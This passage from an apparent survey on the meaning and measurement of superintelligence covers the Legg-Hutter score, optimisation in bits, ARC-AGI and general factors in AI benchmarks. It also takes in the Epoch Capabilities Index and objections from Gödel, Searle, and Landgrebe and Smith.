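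Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, give two further replies in the DeepMind report. They note that researchers often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, because the translator adds only a constant length. They also accept that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest training systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This works well for prediction, where changing the machine alters the number of errors by no more than a constant. It helps less with an agent that is afraid to break a rule, because such an agent never collects the data that would correct it. Adding a drive to explore would help, though Leike and Hutter warn that an agent with a strong enough drive would take actions it expected to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

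The second reply is to restrict the environments to tasks of present or future human interest, or to give those tasks more weight. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. It would also make the definition depend on people again, because somebody would have to decide which tasks interest them.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to the weighting itself. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and point out that simple things such as molecules exist alongside complex ones such as mammals. Some preference for simplicity is hard to avoid, though. No set of weights with a finite total can give infinitely many environments equal shares, so in any list of them the weights must eventually shrink towards zero. This doesn't establish that the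 weight should halve with every bit, so their objection to that specific rule stands.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Some critics argue that general intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. One of them is about learners that see some labelled examples and then guess the labels of new ones. If there are two possible labels and every labelling is equally likely, every learner guesses right 50 per cent of the time on average.

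Suppose a learner has seen three lamps, all of them on, and has to guess whether a fourth is on. Two possible worlds remain, one with the fourth lamp on and one with it off. If both are equally likely, the first three lamps don't help the learner guess, and neither would a million. The theorem's conclusion depends on the assumption that the past carries no information about the future.

Almost every dataset in such a world looks like random noise. Fewer than one random string in a thousand can be described by a program at least 11 bits shorter than the string. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, tested whether real data is like this. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels in several standard datasets far more than random labels would have allowed. They also rearranged tables of data,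 such as records of airline delays and clicks on adverts, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still learned the correct labels better than random ones, although the images had no visual structure. GPT-3, an early large language model, was more likely to produce simple number sequences than complex ones, and so were similar models before any training.

This is good evidence that one learner can do well across many unrelated subjects, because the subjects share a kind of simplicity and the learner is biased towards it. It is weaker evidence about the whole world, since people rarely collect and publish a dataset with no pattern in it. The experiments also tested only prediction, not action.

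Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their score doesn't use. Under a different version of the theorem, which doesn't make that assumption, every learner does badly on some task that another learner does perfectly. This applies to a superintelligence too, but it rules out only a mind that is best at everything. A mind that beats people on nearly every task that comes up in practice could still exist.

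### Yudkowsky: optimisation in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested measuring how small a target an agent can hit. His method ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved. If the agent wants ten coins to show heads and gets all ten, only 1 of the 1,024 possible arrangements is as good. Since 1,024 is 2^10, this is 10 bits of optimisation. If it gets nine heads, 11 arrangements are at least as good, and the figure falls to about 6.5 bits. Each extra bit halves the size of the target, so an agent that achieves 20 bits has hit a target about a thousand times smaller than one that achieves 10.

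By this measure, a superintelligence would be an agent that regularly hit much smaller targets than people could, for many different goals and from the same starting position. The starting position matters because a billionaire can bring about many outcomes that a cleverer poor person can't. The agent also has to succeed regularly, because someone who wins a million-ticket lottery with a single ticket achieves about 20 bits by luck.

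The number of bits depends on how the observer counts outcomes. Suppose an agent opens a safe with a four-digit code. If the outcomes are the 10,000 codes it might have entered, it has achieved about 13.3 bits. If they are "open" and "shut", and each counts equally, it has achieved 1 bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review, makes this choice less arbitrary by using beliefs about what would happen if the agent did nothing. A locked safe would probably stay shut. But different observers may hold different beliefs, much as different reference machines give different weights.

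The observer also needs to know what the agent prefers. If we infer preferences from behaviour alone, we could say that a rock prefers to lie exactly where it is, and it would count as having hit a very small target. Even when the goal is known, a high score need not mean much intelligence, because the measure shows only how unlikely the result would be without optimisation. The online discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of checkers (draughts), which a program can now play provably correctly from the opening position.

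### Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system learns to do things it was not prepared for. If two programs learn to play a new card game equally well, one in ten games and the other in ten million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent. His definition takes account of the range of tasks, how much they differ from what the system has practised, how much knowledge its designers built in, and how much experience it has had. By this definition, a superintelligence would need far less preparation than people to master a wide range of new tasks.

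Goldfeder and colleagues similarly propose timing a system as it learns. Legg and Hutter partly disagree. An agent scores higher on their measure if it learns quickly from experience, because a slow learner misses reward, but the amount of computing an agent uses doesn't affect its score. They argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The example is persuasive about brain size but less so about practice, since we usually think a child who understands something after one explanation is brighter than one who needs fifty.

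Researchers can test Chollet's idea on real systems using ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memory or brute force. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series, systems that would rank about equally on accuracy alone can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest version of the test, which consists of small interactive environments that the system has never seen. It measures efficiency by the number of actions a system needs to solve an environment on first contact. A system beats the test if it needs no more actions than people do, averaged over a set of private environments. Counting actions makes it easy to compare a person with a machine, but a machine could do a vast amount of computing between moves without lowering its score. The comparison also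 uses people as the baseline, even though Chollet's definition doesn't require a human baseline.

The test may also measure something narrower than the definition describes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) includes the objection that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. The definition itself may be too narrow. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. For example, a mind might learn very quickly and then forget everything.

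### What can each measure tell us?

| Measure | Does it put agents in order? | Does it have a ceiling? | Can anyone measure it on a real system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg-Hutter score | Yes, for a fixed reference machine | Yes, AIXI's score | Only roughly, by sampling environments |
| Optimisation in bits | Yes, for a fixed goal and way of counting outcomes | Only within a task that has finitely many outcomes | Yes, if the task is small and well defined |
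| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Yes, for a fixed set of tasks and a fixed measure of cost | No general one, although each task needs some minimum number of actions | Yes, on sample tasks such as ARC-AGI |

The maximum possible optimisation depends on the task, not on the mind performing it. Nobody can achieve more than 10 bits with ten coins, so a child and a superintelligence that can both turn coins over would get the same score. Of these limits, only AIXI's score applies to intelligence in general, and it changes with the choice of reference machine.

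Legg and Hutter suggest estimating a real system's Legg-Hutter score by generating random programs that describe environments, testing the system in each, and weighting the results by program length. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so a tester would have to replace it with a measure that can, such as one that also counts running time. The C-Test, an earlier test of sequence prediction, uses such a measure. One of its easier questions is to continue a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and a harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g). Each question has one answer that is clearly simpler than the alternatives, which makes the result less sensitive to the choice of machine. People who took the test got reasonable results, but it measures only prediction, and Legg and Hutter want tests in which the agent has to act.

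We would also learn little from sampling about the abilities that make superintelligence interesting. Any particular environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−1000), so mastering it would not noticeably change a system's score. A tester who wanted to measure a system's ability in molecular biology or war would have to test those abilities directly and justify choosing them.

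These measures define intelligence without reference to people, but each requires some other choice, such as a reference machine, a way of counting outcomes or a set of tasks. They also don't specify how much intelligence is "super". The only natural threshold on the Legg-Hutter scale is AIXI, which no machine can implement. Any lower threshold has to come from outside the scale, and since "super" means above us, human performance is the obvious choice.

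## Is intelligence one quantity that can keep rising?

The Legg-Hutter score puts every agent on a single scale, and so does ordinary talk of minds "above" or "below" ours. Some critics deny that this scale exists. In their view, intelligence consists of many separate abilities that nobody can add up in a principled way, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

### Kelly, Chollet and "strange intelligence"

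In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) gives a well-known version of this objection. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. He argues that this can't be done, because animals think in different ways and no single measure covers them all. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is dim in many other respects. Kelly expects artificial minds to be equally varied. He thinks none of them will do everything better than we do, because designers have to make trade-offs, as with a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs fairly well but none as well as a specialised tool.

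These two claims are hard to reconcile. If "better at everything" has no meaning, the prediction that no machine will do everything better than people is neither right nor wrong.

François Chollet raised a different difficulty in a 2017 essay, two years before he proposed skill-acquisition efficiency. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary, which begins "Intelligence is situational". Chollet saw the brain as one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture, and thought our environment limits us more than our brains do. Most of what an engineer can do, for example, depends on books, instruments and colleagues.

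Chollet also complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their surroundings. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that this describes humans well from a chimpanzee's perspective. The comparison is fair, because a chimpanzee that grows up in a house full of books still doesn't learn to read them. Culture multiplies what a brain can do, but only if the brain is able to use it. An AI system can also use much of our culture, because so much of it is in writing.

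In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that AI moves along a line from narrow systems through AGI to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort and weight them. Someone could invent a formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different result.

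Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one field. An image classifier might identify thousands of objects correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They say that such a mistake doesn't prove that a system is unintelligent, any more than optical illusions prove that people are. Nor does a high IQ score prove that a system has the broad abilities it might suggest in a person.

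They think superintelligence is unlikely, because we will probably always be better at something than a machine built so differently from us. They don't conclude that the idea is meaningless, and evidence could support or undermine their forecast.

### Three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book

Another criticism is that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* changes the meaning of "intelligence" between steps of its argument. The word sometimes means the ability to do most or all cognitive tasks that people can do, sometimes a single measurable quantity similar to IQ, and sometimes skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.

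The critic's main example is the argument for an intelligence explosion. Its first step is that a machine which surpasses people will also be better at designing AI, which assumes that intelligence is a wide range of abilities. Bostrom then models intelligence as growing at a rate that depends on its current level, which requires intelligence to be a single quantity. The third step is that a superintelligence might have an absurd goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips. The critic finds this plausible for a machine that only plans, but not for a mind that can also reflect on moral dilemmas and question its own aims. If the critic is right, no single meaning of "intelligence" makes all three steps plausible.

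The complaint about goals is the weakest part, because people who understand moral philosophy well have pursued aims that others find appalling. The complaint about the explosion is better. It doesn't refute Good's original argument, which needs only the first meaning, but that argument doesn't establish how fast the improvement would go, even if research gets no harder as it advances. As defenders of Bostrom reply, an AI could improve several abilities at once. But if the abilities are unrelated, each improvement needs its own work, so it matters whether abilities in fact rise together.

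### Do AI abilities rise together?

Psychologists have studied this question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single hidden factor, general intelligence or *g*. His work led to factor analysis, a statistical method that separates the variation shared across tests from the variation specific to each. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies this method to AI, with models in place of test-takers and tasks in place of test items.

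A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation. With five tests, that sum would capture about a fifth of the variation if the tests were unrelated and all of it if they were perfectly correlated. For human tests, the figure is typically 40 to 60 per cent, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

The figures for AI models are mostly higher. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that one factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation across 12 tests. Krakauer found 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports 80 per cent for 14 models on 950 metrics, compared with 9 per cent for shuffled data.

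An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors instead of one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors were correlated, though. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives correlations of 0.43 and 0.51 between comprehension and the other two. The *ADELE technical blog* takes the conflict between one-factor and three-factor results as a sign that the tests in these studies didn't cover enough kinds of ability.

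Using fewer tests inflates the percentages. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first component captures 60 per cent of the variation in five tests but only 51 per cent in 39, so Krakauer's 90 per cent isn't directly comparable with figures from larger sets. Progress over time also inflates them, because new models are better than old ones at almost everything. This makes any two benchmarks look related, much as height and vocabulary are related among children of different ages. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, his figure fell from 90 to 77 per cent, which is still a large general factor.

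After removing the general factor, Krakauer found some pattern in the remaining variation. Models that did unusually well in competition mathematics also did so in graduate-level science, and those that did unusually well in coding also did so on simpler arithmetic problems. Scores from different groups of tests tended to be negatively correlated, but mostly because of the method. Once the general factor is removed, a model that scores above its own average on some tests must score below it on others. With five equally weighted tests, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24.

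He also found that the general factor's share on four benchmarks fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released from September 2024. The later group contains models trained to reason at length before answering, so AI may be becoming more specialised. But it contains only four models, which Krakauer warns is too few to confirm a second factor.

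Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed far more benchmarks than Krakauer did in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component captured about half the variation in scores. The second, which was only borderline significant, was high for models that were good at working through tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI suggests this is because Anthropic was deliberately concentrating on coding and similar work.

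AI abilities might rise together because they all depend on one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything. Or they might be separate, and developers might be paying to improve each of them because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for separate abilities in Anthropic's Claude models, since work on coding didn't make them exceptional at mathematics. If the abilities are separate, AI can still improve broadly as long as developers can fund the work, but we can't assume that it will also improve at things nobody has trained it to do.

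### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses these correlations to summarise each model in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. An ordinary average would be misleading because models take different tests, and 40 per cent on a hard benchmark may be more impressive than 95 per cent on an easy one. The index instead gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. It then assumes that

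expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. If α is 1, a model whose capability is two units higher than the difficulty should score 88 per cent, and one whose capability is one unit lower should score 27 per cent. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI can then compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests they did take. It rescales the results so that its two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150.

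The index predicts most benchmark scores well, which is good evidence that one number can summarise a lot about current models. The index can't establish that models have only one capability, because its formula assumes this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, acknowledges that one model may be better at coding and another at interpreting images. Epoch AI therefore publishes separate indices for some fields, and a model might score 160 in mathematics but 155 overall. A highly specialised model may score low overall despite excelling at its speciality.

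### Why models with a strong general factor can still be uneven

These statistics are compatible with the odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, because factor analysis compares models with each other, while we notice the odd weaknesses by comparing models with people. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on a reading test and 10, 20 and 30 on a vision test. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation. If people average 70 in reading and 95 in vision, the best model is still 20 points ahead of them in reading and 65 points behind in vision.

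Tests on real models show a milder version of this. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) confirmed that the benchmark scores of 156 models share a general factor, then gave ten leading models tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid reopening boxes its earlier moves have ruled out, with a full record of those moves available. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when the boxes appeared only as an image, and 0.99 when the image came with text that added no new information. Several models scored close to zero on the harder image version. Eleven people did almost perfectly when they had the same record. On text versions, the best models matched or beat people.

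The models in this study date from 2025, and later ones may have closed the gap in vision. The study still clearly shows that a model can be strong by the standards of other models and weak by human standards. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that this unevenness depends on the observer. A bat scientist might report that humans have "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

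### One mind can be better at everything

One mind could still be better than another at everything. The table compares two imaginary agents on four abilities, each measured in its own unit.

| Ability | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B after training in vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (problems solved out of 100) | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Translation (accurate pages per hour) | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| Vision (objects found out of 50) | 45 | 30 | 48 |
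| Planning (deliveries scheduled per van) | 22 | 18 | 18 |

At first, A beats B in all four rows, so A ranks higher no matter how many pages of translation we count as equal to one mathematics problem. Mathematicians say that A *dominates* B. After B's training, neither agent dominates the other. Someone who cares mostly about mathematics could reasonably rank A higher, while someone who needs objects found in photographs could reasonably choose B.

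The objection that intelligence has many dimensions doesn't make Bostrom's definition meaningless, because the definition requires a superintelligence to outperform people in "virtually all" domains. This is easier to satisfy than "all", and it allows for a few unavoidable exceptions. In noughts and crosses, for example, an adult who knows the game can always force a draw, even against a superintelligence.

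If abilities were unrelated, one agent would rarely lead another in all of them. Between two evenly matched agents, the chance that either would lead in every ability is 1 in 8 for four abilities and about 1 in 500,000 for 20. An agent is more likely to lead in everything if its average lead is large. Suppose a machine's lead over people varies across 100 domains in a bell curve, and its average lead is twice the standard deviation, a measure of how much the leads vary. The machine would be ahead in about 98 domains, but would have only a 1 in 10 chance of being ahead in all 100. If the average lead grew to three standard deviations, that chance would be 87 per cent. A machine with uneven abilities can therefore come to lead in nearly every domain if its average lead grows faster than the variation in its leads.

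Kelly's trade-offs could stop this from happening. Designers with fixed resources do have to choose which abilities to favour, and Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that a system which spreads finite resources over more tasks will do worse at each. But a machine may use thousands of times as much power as a brain, and it can also contain specialised programs. A general system that passes chess positions to a chess engine plays chess as well as the engine does. Kelly notes that no physical machine beats an average person at everything. But a crane that was also a racing car and a sewing machine would be impractically heavy, whereas adding another program to a computer takes few extra resources. Trade-offs are a good reason to expect the best general system to lose to the best specialised one at many tasks, but a much weaker reason to expect it to lose to people.

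### Why nothing is "ten times smarter"

Dominance puts some pairs of minds in order, but it doesn't measure the distance between them. Lewis uses temperature to explain the problem. The step from 1°C to 2°C is the same size as the step from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water. To say that one thing is ten times another, we need a scale with equal steps and a true zero.

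The Epoch Capabilities Index has no true zero, so GPT-5's score of 150 doesn't make it 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130. An earlier version of the scale gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. Epoch AI says that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis doubts this, because the size of each step depends on the curve in the formula, and other curves can fit the data about as well. Changing the curve would keep the models in roughly the same order but widen some gaps between them and narrow others.

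A measure with a true zero can be just as misleading. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", meaning how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Lewis gives figures of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. Scores on the Epoch index rise fairly steadily while time horizons rise faster and faster, and Lewis argues that the two graphs show much the same thing on different scales. So AI is getting better at most of what we test, but the claim that "intelligence is growing exponentially" is true or false only relative to a particular measure.

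Kelly also asked why people couldn't already be at the limit of intelligence. In chess they aren't, because engines play better than any person, and each ability may have its own limit above the human level. A mind could keep improving as long as any of its abilities had room to grow, even if intelligence isn't a single quantity.

"Ten times" makes sense for some properties of a mind. A program can run ten times as fast, exist in ten times as many copies, or have ten times the odds of beating a particular opponent at chess. An old model running ten times as fast would give the same answers, including the wrong ones, in a tenth of the time.

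## Can a mind be made of mathematics and logic?

People sometimes describe an AI system as a mind made of pure mathematics and logic. The mathematics part is roughly right, because although the machine is silicon and metal, everything it does is arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. Someone with enough paper and a few million years could redo the calculation by hand. But "logic" is misleading, because a modern AI system doesn't deduce its answers from axioms the way some earlier programs did.

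### Deduction and learned networks

John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who gave AI its name in 1955, wanted programs to store knowledge as sentences in formal logic and to decide what to do by proving things. One of his examples was a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. The program's axioms include that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that people can walk around their homes and drive around their county. The program deduces that he should walk to the car and drive to the airport.

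If the axioms are true, the conclusion must be true. But everyday life requires an endless list of axioms. A programmer has to anticipate that the car may have a flat tyre, that someone may have borrowed it, or that the bridge may be closed. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, date a long slump in AI research to about 1975–1995. They credit the recovery after 2000 to faster hardware, more data and an emphasis on neural networks.

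A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights. A tiny one can compute whether a staircase light is on. The staircase has a switch at each end, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. The network counts the switches that are up and passes the count to two units. Unit P passes it on unchanged. Unit Q subtracts 1 and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative. The network's answer is P minus twice Q, where 1 means on and 0 means off.

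| Switches up | P | Q | Answer (P − 2Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In practice, a training program sets the weights. Suppose the network starts by subtracting 1.5 times Q instead of twice Q. With both switches up, its answer is 0.5 when it should be 0. The program calculates which direction reduces the error and moves the weight a little that way, perhaps to 1.75. The answer is now 0.25, and further steps bring it as close to 0 as needed. A large language model learns in broadly the same way, but it has billions of weights or more, and its answer is a probability for each word or part of a word that might come next.

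A logician could state the rule for the light in one line: one switch or the other is up, and not both. The network gets every case right without containing that sentence. It also lacks the guarantee of a proof, and a large network can be badly wrong about a case unlike those in its training. Networks can still write out deductions. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of machine-written mathematical manuscripts from 2026, many in a form that the proof assistant Lean can check. People can also write out deductions, although their nerve cells don't follow the rules of logic either.

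In 1989 George Cybenko and others proved that a neural network with one layer of units can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy, provided it has enough units and its inputs stay within fixed limits. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, accept the theorem but say it proves little about minds. It guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It also assumes that there is a fixed function to approximate, and they doubt that intelligent behaviour is one.

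### The physical Church–Turing thesis

The ordinary Church–Turing thesis is about procedures that a person could follow without using judgement. It doesn't settle whether a computer can do everything a brain does, because a brain may not be following a procedure of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* says that recent writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand this.

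The argument that a computer could match a brain depends on a stronger claim about nature, the physical Church–Turing thesis. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a version in which a universal computer can perfectly simulate any physical system that is finite in the relevant sense. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind. An ordinary computer can do the same calculations to any required accuracy, though some would take enormously longer.

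The argument's first premise is that a brain is a finite physical system that changes according to physical laws. If a computer can calculate those changes, it can calculate which signals the brain would send to the muscles of the mouth and hands. A loudspeaker or robot connected to the computer could then say and do what the person would have said and done. So a computer could in principle do what a brain does. Running the simulation faster than a living brain would give a speed superintelligence, but the argument doesn't show that a mind of higher quality is possible.

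Even if a brain can be simulated in principle, simulating it exactly may be impossible in practice. Writing down the exact quantum state of 300 particles, each with two basic states, can take 2^300 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A brain has roughly 10^26 particles. A practical simulation would therefore need a much coarser description, perhaps of nerve cells and their signals, to be good enough.

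Critics usually deny the premise that physics, or at least the physics of brains, is computable. Nobody has proved it, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* reports a lively debate over whether a Turing machine can match all physical computation. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejects the premise outright. Landgrebe and Smith call it an unsupported conjecture, but their main objection is that nobody could ever obtain the equations for a brain. The philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer could simulate a brain but denied that the simulation would have a mind.

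### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent formal system can express basic arithmetic and an algorithm can check its proofs, then some true statement of arithmetic cannot be proved in it.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He could then construct an arithmetical statement, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". Suppose the system did contain a proof of G. Checking that proof takes only arithmetic, so the system could also prove that the proof exists, which contradicts G, and the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, which is what G means, so G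 is true.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that minds can't be machines, because for any such system we can see that its Gödel sentence G is true and that the system can't prove it. Penrose later developed the argument, and *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes his version. In it, a mathematician considers a system F that supposedly captures all of their reasoning, sees a truth that F can't prove, and concludes, "I deduce that I cannot be F after all." Penrose therefore thinks brains must use some physical process that no computer can simulate.

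But Gödel proved only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. If it is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. A mathematician does better than the system only by knowing that it is consistent. For a system that captures everything the mathematician would ever accept, this means knowing that their own reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. People are not known to be consistent in this way. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he believed to be true, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

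Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that the argument is about what they can establish once they have. But a program can also make and correct mistakes, and we have no proof that human mathematics would end up free of contradictions. At most, the argument shows that if our mathematical reasoning is equivalent to a consistent program, we can't prove mathematically that this particular program is consistent. That is quite possible, since the program might be too long for anyone to understand.

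People also have blind spots of the same sort. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true, but that doesn't mean they have a mental power that Lucas lacks.

If Lucas and Penrose were right, people could establish some mathematical truths that no computer could. That limit might be narrow, because a computer could still surpass people at engineering, politics and most of mathematics, which might count as "virtually all domains of interest". Penrose's version also allows for a machine that isn't an ordinary computer. If brains use some uncomputable physical process, engineers might one day build a device that uses it too.

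### Searle on symbols and understanding

Searle asks us to imagine that he is locked in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He matches the shapes of the characters with the rules, copies out the shapes that the rules specify, and passes them back. To the people outside, the answers look like those of a fluent speaker, but Searle doesn't understand a word. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) concludes more generally that a program consists only of rules for handling symbols by their form, that form alone doesn't give the symbols a meaning, and that running a program is therefore not enough to produce a mind.

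A common reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and still not understand any Chinese. Rapaport (2023) argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that an imitation of an activity can be the real thing if the activity consists of handling information. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulated calculator gives a real sum. Thinking may be more like calculating than like a storm. It is much harder to say whether understanding is too, and philosophers have argued about it for over forty years.

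Searle applied his view to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a 2014 review for The New York Review of Books. He wrote that superintelligent computers could not decide by themselves to kill us, because they would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". In his view, a malicious motive is dangerous only if it is real, and it can't be real without consciousness. He also denied that Deep Blue had literally played chess against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, because it wasn't conscious of the board, its opponent or anything else.

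Deep Blue beat Kasparov, whether or not it was really playing chess. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this point by imagining someone trapped on a life-sized chessboard with robotic pieces that Deep Blue controls. That person would care which moves the program tends to make, and hardly at all whether it deserves to be called a chess player. The article also recalls the faulty trading software that cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, though the software had neither malice nor consciousness. Bostrom had said in a footnote that his argument made no assumption about whether a superintelligence would have "true intentionality", which is roughly what Searle says programs lack.

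MIRI admits that a machine might need something like human consciousness to plan as well as we do, in which case a lack of consciousness would limit what it could achieve. Searle can't easily argue this, because he said in his 1990 lecture that a computer could obviously simulate the operations of a brain, just as it can simulate the weather or the stock market. A good enough simulation of an engineer's brain would produce the engineer's designs, and a factory could build them even if the computer didn't understand them. Searle's argument, if sound, would limit only what a machine understands or experiences. This matters for whether anyone could wrong the machine or make it suffer, but much less for what the machine could do to us.

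In the same lecture, Searle argues that computation isn't a physical property like mass, because an observer has to decide which physical states count as 0 and which as 1. He says that with a suitably contrived choice, the molecules in the wall behind him were running the word processor WordStar. He grants that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, since nobody can program or control it, but he still thinks that whether something counts as a computer depends on an observer's interpretation. If he is right, "made of mathematics" describes how we interpret a machine, though its voltages would still steer a missile or print a page however we interpreted them.

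### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think a machine with human-level intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition 2025), is the fullest statement of the case. Saba (2022), reviewing the first edition, called it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI.

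Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is physical. They argue that intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body and brain in its surroundings, and that no mathematics can model such systems well enough. A computer can only run a model, so without an adequate one it has nothing to run. They use "complex" to mean more than complicated. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that the book attributes to complex systems. For example, their parts come and go and change functions, their boundaries shift, and small initial differences can grow into large ones.

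A complex system is also non-ergodic, which means that following one case for a long time can give a different average from looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with £100, and each toss of a coin multiplies her money by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average across a crowd of players grows by 5 per cent with each toss, because a few very lucky players keep it up. But one win and one loss turn £100 into £90, so almost everyone who keeps playing ends up nearly broke.

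Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine that learns from examples has a related problem. Its training doesn't guarantee success unless new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and people and societies keep changing. This is a fair warning about AI systems in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't prove that modelling is impossible. The gamble is an awkward example, because two lines of arithmetic model it perfectly well. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that it doesn't generalise to real complex systems.

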